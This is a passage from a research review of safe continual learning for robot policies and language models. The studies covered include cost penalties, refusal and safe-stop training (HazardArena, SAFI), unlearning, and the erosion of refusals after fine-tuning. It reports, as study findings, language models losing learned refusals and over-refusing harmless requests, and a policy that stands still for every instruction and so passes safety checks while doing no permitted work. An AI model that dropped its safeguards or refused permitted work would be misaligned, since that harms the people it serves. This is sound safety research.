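These results show that a policy can remember how to run without staying within the speed limit. On Ant, PPO+EWC forgot almost nothing, but its cost was more than twelve times that of CPO. CPO forgot the most on both robots, but its cost was fairly low. PPO+EWC broke the limit, as expected, because its reward favours speed and its training doesn't take cost into account, so EWC preserved a policy that had learned to run fast.

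Safe EWC did well on both counts, but its robots ran more slowly. A speed limit is an easy test for a method of this kind, though, because a robot that has forgotten how to run cannot break it. On HalfCheetah, for example, experience replay reached a reward of only 505, against 2,079 for PPO, and its cost was also low, at 667.

Replay, which worked best for vision-language-action models, ran out of memory on Ant and on the arm. So there are no replay results for the arm, where an unskilled policy can do damage.

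### A penalty that probably had no effect

Coursey and colleagues also tested a version of Safe EWC on HalfCheetah that adds β times the cost to the training loss and leaves the reward unchanged. Its total cost was 6,423, compared with 393 for the normal version. They suggest that the cost term was too weak relative to the other loss terms.

However, this version's results match those of PPO+EWC to the last digit: a reward of 2,036.6 ± 555.9, forgetting of 0.242 and a cost of 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4. Two different training methods are very unlikely to produce the same averages and spreads.

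The likely reason is that the added term has no gradient. Training adjusts the weights θ in the direction that reduces the loss. A cost that the simulator has already recorded is a fixed number, so changing θ does not change it:

∇_θ [L(θ) + βC] = ∇_θ L(θ).

The loss becomes larger, but the direction of every update stays the same, so with the same random seeds, the training run would be identical to one with PPO+EWC. In the normal version, the cost lowers the score of the action that led to it. PPO multiplies that score by a ratio that depends on the action's probability under the current weights, so the cost can influence learning.

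The paper and its appendix do not explain the match, and a copying error could also have caused it. Either way, the comparison is not evidence that a safety penalty belongs in the reward rather than the loss. PPO-Lag is a counterexample from the same study. It puts cost into the training objective in a form that does depend on the policy's probabilities, and its total cost on HalfCheetah was 831.

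### The arm and the mug

Safe Continual World adapts three tabletop tasks from *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark for a simulated Sawyer arm. The arm learns to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, training for two million time steps on each, and then repeats the sequence. Coursey and colleagues chose tasks that standard methods can learn fairly quickly. All three involve reaching forward and pushing, so skill at one might help with the next.

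The cost is the tilt of the coffee mug, which stands at a random position between the arm and its goal. Each episode lasts 500 steps, even if the mug falls over. The policy is a small network that receives positions and orientations, including the mug's, as numbers. It receives no camera images or written instructions. All the experiments ran in simulation, whereas *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) concerns adaptation after a policy has moved to a real robot.

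Success is a running average during training. The figures after ± are standard deviations across five seeds and all three tasks.

| Method | Success rate | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| CPO | 0.85 ± 0.24 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.12 ± 0.22 | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
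| PPO+EWC | 0.88 ± 0.17 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 ± 0.24 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| CF-EWC | 0.79 ± 0.19 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID both put an adjustable weight on cost. CPPO-PID sets this weight with a PID controller, which also reacts to how fast the cost is rising.

On average, PPO+EWC forgot less than PPO and had a higher cost, while CPO forgot more than PPO and had a lower cost. This resembles the pattern in the running robots, but the evidence is much weaker because most of the standard deviations exceed the averages. Cost cannot be negative, so standard deviations this large suggest that a few runs had very high costs.

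CPO's apparent advantage over PPO comes entirely from the tap task, where PPO's cost was 289,831 ± 362,416 and CPO's was 106,108 ± 39,016. With five seeds each, the difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. On the other two tasks, CPO's average cost was about twice PPO's.

Differences in set-up also make the methods harder to compare. The experimenters tuned each method separately, so PPO had a network of 32 neurons and PPO+EWC had one of 128. They tuned the safe methods on the first task alone and PPO+EWC for reward on the first two tasks. Comparisons among PPO+EWC, Safe EWC and CF-EWC are the most reliable because these three used the same network and training settings.

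It's also hard to say how often the mug fell. The 2025 study describes its totals as sums over time steps. If they are, a mug that lies on its side for a whole episode adds 45,000, and CPO's total would amount to about one and a half such episodes out of 4,000 in each visit to a task. But the study also reports that PPO+EWC ignored the speed limit on HalfCheetah, and PPO+EWC's total of 25,044 for the undamaged robot would mean that it exceeded the limit in only 2.5 per cent of a million steps. The totals may therefore be sums of averages that the software logged less often. They can be used to rank the methods on one benchmark, but not to count accidents.

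### Why Safe EWC rarely finished a task

The results for the individual tasks make it hard to accept Coursey and colleagues' view that Safe EWC is the best compromise between success, forgetting and safety on the arm.

| Task | PPO: success, cost | PPO+EWC: success, cost | Safe EWC: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | 0.90, 289,831 | 0.79, 236,858 | 0.03, 16,750 |
| Button | 1.00, 4,296 | 1.00, 39,557 | 0.39, 42,172 |
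| Drawer | 0.77, 42,504 | 0.85, 114,344 | 0.00, 16,121 |

Safe EWC lowered the cost on the tap and drawer tasks, which the arm almost never completed. On the button task, which the arm partly learned, Safe EWC's cost was slightly higher than PPO+EWC's and about ten times PPO's. Nothing in these results suggests that the arm learned to work carefully around the mug.

Its low forgetting has the same cause. The normalised score of 0.070 corresponds to a loss of about one percentage point from a success rate of 14 per cent. CPPO-PID's score of −0.618 is so far below zero because an improvement of less than one percentage point is divided by a success rate of about 1 per cent.

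The study attributes the low success rates to an inherent conflict between safety and success in this environment. PPO's results on the button task suggest that this isn't the full explanation. PPO has no safety term, yet it always pushed the button and had the lowest cost of any method on that task. An arm that has learned the task well may go straight to the button and spend less time near the mug.

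The value of β is a more likely cause of Safe EWC's trouble. Rewards in Meta-World range from 0 to 10 per step, and *Meta-World+* (2025) describes a similar scale for the current reward functions. With β = 5, a tilt of 2 degrees cancels the highest possible reward, and a mug on its side subtracts 450 points per step. If the mug falls at step 100 and stays down, the penalty over the remaining 400 steps is 180,000, which equals the maximum reward from 36 episodes. Under this reward, the arm does best to stay away from the mug, and therefore from the goal behind it.

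The β of 5 came from the running robots, where the cost at each step was 0 or 1. The same rule, maximum reward divided by maximum cost, would give 10/90, or about 0.11, for the arm, so the penalty was about 45 times as strong as the rule implies. Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of the reward can reduce success, but they report no other value of β on the arm. Without a repeat at a β near 0.1, the experiment is mainly a test of a badly scaled penalty, and it leaves open whether EWC can preserve careful behaviour that an arm has learned.

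CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID may have trained under a much stricter limit than the study intended. The study set their cost ceiling to 25 on the grounds that a tilt of 25 degrees should be acceptable, but its formulas apply the ceiling to the accumulated cost. Over 500 steps without discounting, a constant tilt of 0.05 degrees reaches the ceiling, and a fallen mug exceeds it in a single step. If the software applied the ceiling as the formulas define it, this may partly explain why PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID hardly learned the tasks.

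### Why freeing the unsafe weights did not help

CF-EWC and PPO+EWC differ only in how they estimate importance. CF-EWC's total cost was 3 per cent lower than PPO+EWC's on the arm, 2 per cent lower on HalfCheetah and 1 per cent higher on Ant. All three differences are much smaller than the spreads.

The algorithm's design explains much of this. During the first task, CF-EWC has no earlier weights to protect, so it is the same as PPO, and nothing in its training discourages the arm from hitting the mug. On later tasks, weights with low importance can change freely, but only the new task's reward determines how they change. According to *Meta-World+*, the reward functions contain minimal information about avoiding obstacles. A weight that contributed to tipping the mug can therefore change without making the arm tip it less often. Coursey and colleagues also conclude that letting a network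 forget unsafe behaviour does not teach it safe behaviour.

Another difficulty is that the cost in the formula is the mug's tilt at that moment, but the push that knocks the mug over happens while it is still upright. The harmful push therefore counts almost in full as behaviour to protect. After the fall, every remaining step has a cost of 90, so anything the arm does, including backing away, counts at only 1/91 of full weight.

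A single accident could also remove most of the protection for an entire task, because the algorithm estimates importance from one episode. If the mug falls at step 100 of that episode, the 500 samples together count as much as about 104 samples without cost, so the estimated importance of a typical weight drops to about a fifth of its usual value. This might be why CF-EWC forgot more than PPO+EWC on the arm, although it forgot slightly less on the running robots.

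Coursey and colleagues suggest that future work could identify and protect the weights that matter for safety, or replay safety-critical situations. With replay, the kitchen arm would store episodes in which it slows down for a hand and train on them again during knife practice.

### Why cost rises when the task changes

The rule about the mug stays the same throughout Safe Continual World. Yet CPO's cost rose sharply when it moved from the tap task to the button task, and again on its second visit to the button task. In another set of training curves, violations increased at the start of new tasks for CPO, PPO+EWC and Safe EWC.

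Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO catastrophically forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes. They contrast it with Safe EWC, whose cost did not jump when the arm switched to the button. But Safe EWC succeeded on the tap only 3 per cent of the time, and a policy that hardly reaches for anything has few chances to hit a mug, even if it has forgotten the constraint. Coursey and colleagues also note that Safe EWC probably prioritised safety over performance.

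CPO's first rise in cost may have a simpler explanation. When the task switches, the network still has the weights it had at the end of the tap task, so any extra cost before the first update must come from the new situation, not from forgetting. The button is a different object in a different place, and the mug stands between the arm and its new goal, so the arm may meet the mug in positions that were rare in tap training. The arm also has to try new movements to find out what earns reward. CPO chooses its updates using estimates of future cost, and estimates learned on the tap task may be wrong for the button.

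Forgetting is more plausible on the second visit, since CPO had by then trained on the button for two million steps. Its success rate there had dropped by 0.24 on average when it returned, although the spread was 0.38. But the arm may have forgotten the route to the button rather than any habit of avoiding the mug, and it would probably bump into things while relearning the route. The other methods give this explanation only mixed support. PPO kept almost all its skill at the button and had a very low cost there, but PPO+EWC kept the skill equally well and had nine times the cost.

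*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) points to a third possibility, that performance on old tasks drops temporarily when training on a new one begins. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) introduced the term "stability gap" for this drop. Tests at the end of each task miss it because the network has recovered by then. The 2022 paper therefore recommends testing after every update, especially in safety-critical applications.

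Pusch and colleagues looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning. They made three versions of each of two simple balancing problems by transforming the numbers that describe the state, leaving the physics and the reward unchanged. They introduced the versions one at a time, but kept training the network on all the earlier ones in equal shares. They tested performance every 15 steps early in each stage, with 50 seeds. For all four algorithms, performance on earlier versions dropped sharply after at least one switch, then partly or fully recovered.

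Lack of old data cannot explain this drop, because the network had full access to the earlier tasks. The researchers took the weights from before and after each stage and tested networks at points on a straight line between them. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high all along the line. Good intermediate weights therefore existed, but training went through worse ones. If the same happens to an arm's habit of avoiding a mug, the arm could be less safe for a while during an update, even though it is safe before and after. Pusch and colleagues measured reward, however, so the effect on safety costs remains untested.

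The three explanations lead to different predictions, which an experiment could check by running saved policies without further training:

| Explanation | Cost on the new task before the first update | Cost on the old task after some updates |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation | High | Little changed |
| Lasting forgetting | Little changed | High until the robot practises the old task again |
| Stability gap | Little changed | High at first, then lower as training continues |

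Coursey and colleagues do not report these measurements. Their cost curves track only the policy being trained on the current task, so they cannot separate the effect of the new situation from that of the updates. To separate such effects, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, recommends comparing fixed and updated systems under both stable and changing conditions. It also recommends testing immediately after each update and retesting under earlier conditions.

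The right remedy depends on why the arm hits the mug. If it has forgotten how to avoid the mug at the tap, replaying tap episodes may help. If it never learned to get past the mug on the way to the button, remembering the tap task perfectly will not prevent the collision, and the robot would need tighter limits while it learns.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a system that tightens safety limits as conditions change. One rule sets the limit for each step by dividing the remaining safety budget by the number of steps left. With a budget of 25 for 500 steps, each step may use at most 0.05. If the robot uses 15 in the first 100 steps, the limit for each of the other 400 falls to 0.025. Another rule tightens the limits when conditions are likely to change faster than the robot has adapted in the past.

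In a simulated motorway-merging task, this system had fewer violations than both a policy without limits and one with fixed limits. Tomashevskiy did not test it on manipulation. The component that detects changing conditions received the traffic density, the other drivers' behaviour and the sensor noise directly from the simulator. A robot arm in a kitchen would have to detect changes from its own sensors, such as the fact that it was now holding a knife.

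## Does a robot still refuse and stop safely after fine-tuning on new tasks?

Besides avoiding a mug while doing a permitted task, a home robot must refuse some instructions altogether, such as pushing a fork into a power strip. If it has begun a task that it should not finish, it must stop without dropping what it is holding. When the abilities to refuse and stop safely depend on the policy's weights, any later round of fine-tuning can change them.

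Two robot studies from 2026 found that robots learned to refuse and to stop safely when trained on examples of those behaviours, but not from ordinary task training. Each study covers a single round of training, so neither shows whether the behaviours survive when the robot learns more tasks. The closest evidence on that comes from language models.

### Learning a task also teaches its dangerous version

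*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs hazardous tasks with safe ones that need the same movements. For example, a robot arm moves the same way to put a power bank on a tray or on a stove, but putting it on the stove can start a fire. The team fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, with no hazardous instructions in the training data, and tested them on both the safe and the hazardous tasks. As the VLAs got better at the safe tasks, they also completed the hazardous ones more often. By the end of training, Pi0 completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the hazardous ones.

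The team repeated the test with Pi0 on a real arm, using five groups of tasks, each with two safe instructions and one hazardous one. The arm attempted each instruction 100 times. A soft mannequin stood in for a baby, the power strip was unplugged and the cigarette was unlit. The table shows success rates in per cent, first for a policy trained only on safe tasks and then for one also trained on examples of refusing.

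| Task group | Safe tasks, no refusal examples | Hazard completed, no refusal examples | Safe tasks, with refusal examples | Hazard completed, with refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discarding valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
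| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

After fine-tuning without refusal examples, the arm carried out the hazardous instruction in 198 of 500 trials. The team did not measure whether Pi0 refused these instructions before fine-tuning, so this result does not show that fine-tuning removed an existing tendency to refuse. Training improved the policy's ability to perform the movements, and the policy used that ability for both safe and hazardous instructions.

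Chen and colleagues suspect that the pretrained models inside VLAs contain knowledge about hazards, and that training on actions suppresses or bypasses it. Their evidence is that Qwen3-VL-32B, a large vision-language model, recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their test from an image and the instruction. But none of the four robot policies was built on that model, so the result shows only that a vision-language model can contain such knowledge. To show that this training suppressed it, they would have to test the same model before and after fine-tuning.

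### Why a low completion rate can be mere clumsiness

An arm that fails to push a fork into a socket may have refused, or it may have missed. *HazardArena* therefore records three events in each simulated trial:

- **Attempt:** the gripper comes within ten centimetres of the relevant object.
- **Commit:** the gripper or the object reaches a position from which the harm is about to follow, such as the opening of the socket. This counts even if the arm has dropped the object on the way.
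- **Success:** the simulator registers the completed hazard.

OpenVLA-OFT had the lowest completion rate on hazardous tasks of the four policies, about 6 per cent on average. But it also had the lowest rate on safe tasks, about 7 per cent, and it began 43 per cent of the hazardous ones, so it mostly failed to complete them for lack of skill. Further training on safe tasks until it became useful would probably make it more dangerous too.

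The same problem can make one policy look cautious on particular tasks. Pi0 contaminated a dog's bowl in 29 per cent of trials and completed the safe version of the task in 36 per cent. The lower rate came from failures at the last step, since Pi0 reached the commit stage in 72 per cent of the hazardous trials and only 65 per cent of the safe ones.

A real refusal should lower all three rates on the hazardous instruction without changing success on the safe version. Pi0 came close to this pattern only for microwaving an egg, with a commit rate of 11 per cent against 35 per cent for the safe version. Even then, the arm began the hazardous task in 65 per cent of trials.

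### Teaching refusal by example

Chen and colleagues used a motion planner to generate one refusal example for every safe demonstration. In each example, the robot receives a hazardous instruction, begins the harmless part of the movement, approaches the work area and returns to its starting position before the commit stage. The network learns to copy these movements just as it copies the safe demonstrations.

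On the real arm, hazardous completions fell from 198 to 2 in 500 trials. The arm still succeeded at 47.4 per cent of the safe tasks, which need the same movements, so clumsiness cannot explain the drop. In simulation, Pi0's commit rate on hazardous tasks fell from 61 to 6 per cent, so it usually turned back well before the end. The real-arm results include only completed hazards, although the experimenters also labelled videos in which the arm began the dangerous movement. The 0.4 per cent completion rate therefore does not measure how often the fork came close to the socket.

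Success on individual tasks also changed, even though the average stayed stable. It rose by 18 points for discarding a cigarette safely, but fell by 7 points for the task with the valuables and by 6 for the one with the baby. A team that adds refusal examples should check each permitted task separately.

The refusal examples and the tests came from the same collection of scenarios, so the results mainly concern kinds of hazard that somebody had foreseen, and it is less clear whether the refusals extend to others. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered in pairs where the safe and hazardous versions look and sound almost the same, such as handing different objects to a baby. The real arm avoided the hazardous handover in all 100 trials, but those trials used only one such instruction. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy may learn surface patterns that go with refusals without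 learning what makes an action dangerous. For example, a kitchen arm trained this way might refuse to hand a child a bread knife but still hand over scissors.

They also tested an alternative that leaves the policy unchanged. A separate vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image and blocks any task it classifies as hazardous. It detected 77 per cent of hazards on average and wrongly blocked 10 per cent of safe tasks. It missed every hazard to property, including the disposal of valuables. Fine-tuning the policy does not change this separate model, so its output for the same instruction and image stays the same.

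When the judge blocks a task, the arm holds still and may also open its gripper. This is harmless if the gripper is empty, but if the arm is already carrying a pan of hot oil, opening it drops the pan.

### Stopping a task that is already under way

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, studied such cases in simulation. They started from a known weakness of language models, which may refuse a harmful request but still continue a harmful answer if someone supplies the first few words. Similarly, a robot policy might never start a prohibited task but finish one that is already halfway done.

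Their takeover test checks for this:

1. The original policy, which has no prohibition, begins the task.
2. At a chosen moment, a policy trained not to do the task takes control. The early takeover comes ten control steps after the first command to close the gripper. The later one comes halfway between that command and the end of the task.
3. The experimenters record whether the robot finishes the task and whether anything falls.

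One tested policy had learned refusals modelled on those in *HazardArena*, with movements back to the starting position. It never turned on a stove that it was supposed to leave off when it began from the normal starting state, but it did so in 97.5 per cent of trials after an early takeover and in all trials after a later one. When a wine bottle was already in the gripper, the policy never completed the prohibited placement, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have given it a perfect score. However, it dropped the bottle in 65 per cent of the later takeovers.

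The training examples may explain the stove result. The interruptions in the stove task came before the arm touched the knob, and typically earlier than the later takeover, so the policy had few examples of turning back from the situations in which it failed. This explanation does not fit the bottle, where the interruptions typically came later than the takeover. However, some of the examples ended with the gripper opening, which could have taught the policy to let go.

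### Training the robot to hold still

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), uses demonstrations of the prohibited task but changes the actions in them. The policy they used, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs chunks of eight actions. Each action consists of seven numbers, six for the arm's movement and one for the gripper. For every moment in a demonstration, SAFI keeps the camera images, joint readings and instruction, and replaces the recorded chunk with a holding target:

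target_k,j = h_j for the six movement numbers,

target_k,7 = g_1 for the gripper.

Here k runs from 1 to 8, h_j is the value for no movement in coordinate j, and g_1 is the first gripper command in the demonstrator's recorded chunk. The target is to keep the arm still and the gripper as it was at that moment, so a gripper holding a bottle stays closed and an open, empty one stays open.

Training then minimises the sum of two errors with equal weight:

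L(θ) = L_hold(θ) + L_retain(θ).

L_hold is the average absolute difference between the policy's output and the holding targets. L_retain is the same average difference, measured against the original demonstrations of the suite's other nine tasks, which the robot is still allowed to do. The main experiments used up to 300 training updates.

A zero movement is not necessarily a zero in the network's output, because VLAs work with scaled commands. Under the usual percentile scaling,

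h_j = 2 (0 − q_0.01) / (q_0.99 − q_0.01) − 1.

If the percentiles for one direction are −1 and 3 millimetres per step, "no movement" is scaled to −0.5. If a later update recalculates the percentiles as −4 and 4 millimetres, an output of −0.5 moves the arm by −2 millimetres at every step, so the arm drifts if the policy still produces the old holding output. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the original scaling. A team that adds tasks later would have to do the same or retrain the policy to hold still.

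### How well the holds worked

The tests covered eleven prohibited tasks from three LIBERO suites, with a separate policy trained for each prohibition. The table compares SAFI with some of the alternatives. Gradient ascent trains the policy to get the prohibited demonstrations wrong. NPO-RT lowers the policy's preference for the actions in those demonstrations and also trains it on the permitted tasks. Numbers are percentages, averaged over the three suites with equal weight.

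| Policy | Prohibited task completed from the start | Completed after takeover | Physical incidents after takeover | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1 | 99.7 | 12.1 | 95.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO-RT | 1.5 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 95.9 |
| Return-home refusals | 0.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 87.8 |
| SAFI | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 94.6 |

All four retrained policies seem to obey the prohibition from the normal starting state, but their results differ in the takeover test. NPO-RT, for example, almost never completed a prohibited task from the start but completed nearly a third of those it took over.

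The fall in incidents from 12.1 per cent to zero exaggerates the gain in safety. The experimenters count a drop when an object is more than ten centimetres below its height at takeover and touches neither the gripper nor its goal for two consecutive steps. An object released above a basket can meet this definition as it falls. About 10 of the 12.1 percentage points come from the LIBERO-Object suite, where every incident happened in a successful run that ended with the object touching the basket. The comparison with the other retrained policies is more informative because some of them dropped objects without completing the task.

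The team tracked the held object on the Spatial and Object suites. Under SAFI, the object ended up an average of 3.1 centimetres from its position at takeover, and the gripper was still touching it in 97.3 per cent of trials. With the return-home refusals, the object moved 27.6 centimetres.

SAFI failed mainly on a task in which the robot had to pick up a bowl from between a plate and a small dish and put it on the plate. After the later takeover, the policy completed this prohibited placement in 27.5 per cent of trials. When the team doubled the observation time to 440 steps, the rate rose to about 37.5 per cent, and the share of trials with the bowl still in the gripper fell from 72.5 to 32.5 per cent. A learned hold can weaken while the robot waits, so someone may need to take the object or switch to another controller.

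### Which examples the hold depends on

Liu and colleagues also trained policies with parts of the data left out. The two numbers in each cell are for the Spatial and Object suites.

| Training examples | Prohibited task completed after takeover | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Holding targets and permitted tasks (SAFI) | 3.4 / 0.3 | 96.9 / 93.1 |
| Permitted tasks only | 99.7 / 100.0 | 98.3 / 96.7 |
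| Holding targets only | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Holding targets before the first grasp, and permitted tasks | 100.0 / 98.7 | 98.9 / 93.1 |

When the nine permitted tasks were left out of training, the policy lost all of them within 300 updates. It had learned to stand still whatever the instruction, which gave it nearly perfect safety scores, so a safety test alone would miss this catastrophic forgetting.

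Further training on permitted tasks alone did not weaken the prohibited skill, so a team cannot expect a robot to lose an unwanted ability just by practising other tasks.

The last row of the table bears on which safety examples to store. Holding targets taken only from the start of the task suppressed completion from the normal starting state, but the policy still almost always finished the task after takeover. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole task reduced completion after takeover to 0.6 per cent in both suites. A replay store for safe stops therefore needs examples from every stage of a task. Similarly, replay for ordinary skills worked better with complete demonstrations than with a few isolated time steps.

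These results come from simulation and one training seed. Each policy had only one prohibition, so the experiments don't show whether a robot can learn a second without weakening the first. The team also chose tasks in which a scripted hold prevented both completion and accidents. Holding still would be wrong for an arm whose blade is already pressing on a finger, and Liu and colleagues note that a robot may need to make a controlled movement when objects are unstable or contact has already occurred.

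The prohibition is also too narrow for the kitchen arm. SAFI teaches the robot to hold still throughout a forbidden task, but not to pause a permitted one, such as cutting bread, when a hand appears.

### Constrained training and unlearning

Constrained training can also train safety into the weights, by keeping the policy's average cost below a limit. SafeVLA (2025) applies this approach to a VLA. Chen and colleagues group SafeVLA with methods that mainly address risks in how a robot carries out a task, and say these methods do not directly test whether the robot should refuse a feasible but hazardous instruction.

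If a team later adds a task to SafeVLA by cloning demonstrations, that training doesn't enforce the ceiling on safety cost. Some careful behaviour might survive, particularly if the update is small or the new demonstrations are careful too. To enforce the ceiling again, the team would need the original cost function and a way for the robot to practise the old tasks, which usually means a simulator. The team could test whether SafeVLA's safe behaviour lasts by measuring its cost on those tasks before and after the cloning.

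Machine unlearning tries to remove a specific behaviour from a trained model. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) raises the policy's error on the unwanted behaviour while training it to keep its other skills. The training also includes situations that closely resemble the unwanted ones but should stay unaffected. The method updates the visual encoder, the link between vision and language, and the action layers in turn, because removing a behaviour from one part can leave traces in another.

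With OpenVLA-7B on data from real robots, the method had a safety violation rate of 5 per cent and completed 78 per cent of tasks. Plain gradient ascent had the same violation rate but completed only 40 per cent. Removing the terms that preserve other skills lowered violations to 4 per cent and task success to 64 per cent. As with SAFI, the policy stays useful only if training includes the permitted behaviour.

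An unwanted behaviour can also return without further training. When Ranjan and Polyzou compressed the policy by storing its weights with 4 bits each, the violation rate rose from 5 to 8 per cent. Developers often compress large models before installing them on robots, so a safety test of the uncompressed version may underestimate the violation rate.

Liu and colleagues adapted this method to OpenVLA-OFT and ran the takeover test on it. The policy completed prohibited tasks in 0.4 per cent of trials from the start and 30.9 per cent after takeover, with incidents in 20.3 per cent. The outputs of their adaptation changed after they saved and reloaded it, so these figures are weak evidence about the original method. The incidents still point to a general difficulty, which is that raising the error on one action does not specify what the policy should do instead, and it might, for example, let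 go of a bottle.

### Refusals after fine-tuning in language models

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat refusal as the first of two tasks learned in sequence. They trained LLaMA2-7B, a language model, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it on harmless data from maths problems, film reviews or programming. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely after this fine-tuning.

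| Method | After maths | After film reviews | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

This experiment tracks refusal behaviour that the model had already learned, which the *HazardArena* experiments did not. The new task strongly affected how much of that behaviour survived plain fine-tuning. EWC did little to preserve it after maths training, and had also done little to preserve the skills of large robot policies.

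Dark Experience Replay stores harmful requests together with the model's original output scores, z, for the possible next words. During fine-tuning it minimises

L_new(θ) + λ E[ ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² ],

where x is a stored request and f_θ(x) is the new model's scores for it. The second term grows when the model begins to respond differently from the version that refused. For maths, the store held 250 examples, 5 per cent of the size of the new training set. Accuracy on maths problems was 22.0 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent after plain fine-tuning. Learning without Forgetting stores no old requests and instead keeps the model's internal features close to their old values on the new task's data.

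In a harder version of the experiment, a tenth of the new training data was harmful. Dark Experience Replay still kept unsafe answers to 2.3 per cent after maths training, or 3.5 per cent with only 50 stored examples. But the model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3 per cent after plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the extra safety data. The stored examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, with none of the harmless look-alikes from the original safety training, which may have made the problem worse.

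In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which is closer to a VLA because it reads images as well as text. They trained it on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. Another model then graded Gemma's answers to unrelated questions for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. The average score rose from about 1 to 71 for questions with images, and reached 41 for text-only questions.

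The difference was larger when training was restricted to low-rank updates of rank 8, with a score of 39 with images and about 1 without. A text-only test would therefore have missed nearly all of the damage. The model that had reached 71 dropped to 41 after further fine-tuning on harmless data from another domain, which is still far above its original level.

This experiment used deliberately harmful data, so it doesn't predict what happens when a robot learns to cut bread from ordinary demonstrations. It is more relevant to demonstrations that contain unsafe behaviour, such as an operator regularly moving the knife across somebody's hand. But Gulati and Raval measured the damage in written answers, and the effect on a robot's movements could be larger or smaller.

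### What carries over to a robot arm

Keeping safety examples in the training mix probably works for robots too. It preserved refusals in language models, and the robot experiments show that a VLA can learn refusals and holds from examples. Replay also prevents much of the forgetting of ordinary robot skills. But these results don't show how many refusal examples a robot arm needs, because 250 written requests cover a different range of situations from 250 camera observations.

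Physical refusal is harder partly because an arm has to keep producing safe commands for as long as the situation lasts, while a language model can refuse in one sentence. Suppose the arm has a 0.1 per cent chance of resuming a prohibited movement at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 400 steps, the chance that it resumes at least once is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33 per cent. Real errors are not independent, but the growing failure rate in the bowl task shows why the length of a test matters.

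Whether a refusal is safe also depends on the arm's current state. The same refusal can be safe with an empty gripper and dangerous with a full one, because the robot could drop what it is holding, a risk that a written refusal doesn't carry. A correct answer in words also doesn't guarantee a safe movement. Li and colleagues describe results from the AgentSafe benchmark in which agents noticed a hazard but failed to produce a safe plan. Even if a VLA's language model correctly says that a fork doesn't belong in a socket, evaluators still need to watch what the arm does.

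The effect of repeated updates is the largest uncertainty. Li and colleagues use "safety drift" to mean unintended changes in safe behaviour when a team updates a deployed VLA. *HazardArena* and SAFI each measure behaviour after only one round of robot training, Alssum and colleagues add only one task after safety training, and Gulati and Raval do not study repeated fine-tuning. Ranjan and Polyzou warn that repeated unlearning could gradually damage a robot's actions or its understanding of instructions, but they leave sequences of unlearning requests to future work.

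In a test over several rounds, experimenters would first train the kitchen arm to refuse certain instructions and to hold still partway through prohibited tasks. They would then add new tasks one at a time, such as handling cups or knives, with and without stored safety examples. After each round, they would count how often the arm begins, nearly completes and completes each hazardous task, and repeat the takeovers. They would also need to test the permitted tasks, since an arm that had learned to stand still for every instruction would pass all the other checks.

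## Can a safety critic learned on earlier tasks protect later learning?

When a team trains refusals and holds into the policy, every later task trains the same weights. A safety critic can be a separate network that the team leaves unchanged while the policy learns something new. In a method Srinivasan and colleagues proposed in 2020, a robot learns on an easy task which actions lead to failure, and the resulting critic then limits what it tries on a harder one. A related fixed critic has since reduced accidents on a real arm, though only while the arm was improving at a single task. There is much less evidence that a critic protects learning across different tasks.

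### Learning to fail first

The method, SQRL, has two phases. In pre-training, the policy practises an easy task while the critic learns from its failures. This happens where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation or on a slow-moving robot. Engineers only have to supply an indicator that marks a state as failed, such as "the object is on the floor". The harder task in the second phase must have the same states, actions and failure indicator, but its reward, physics and starting positions may differ.

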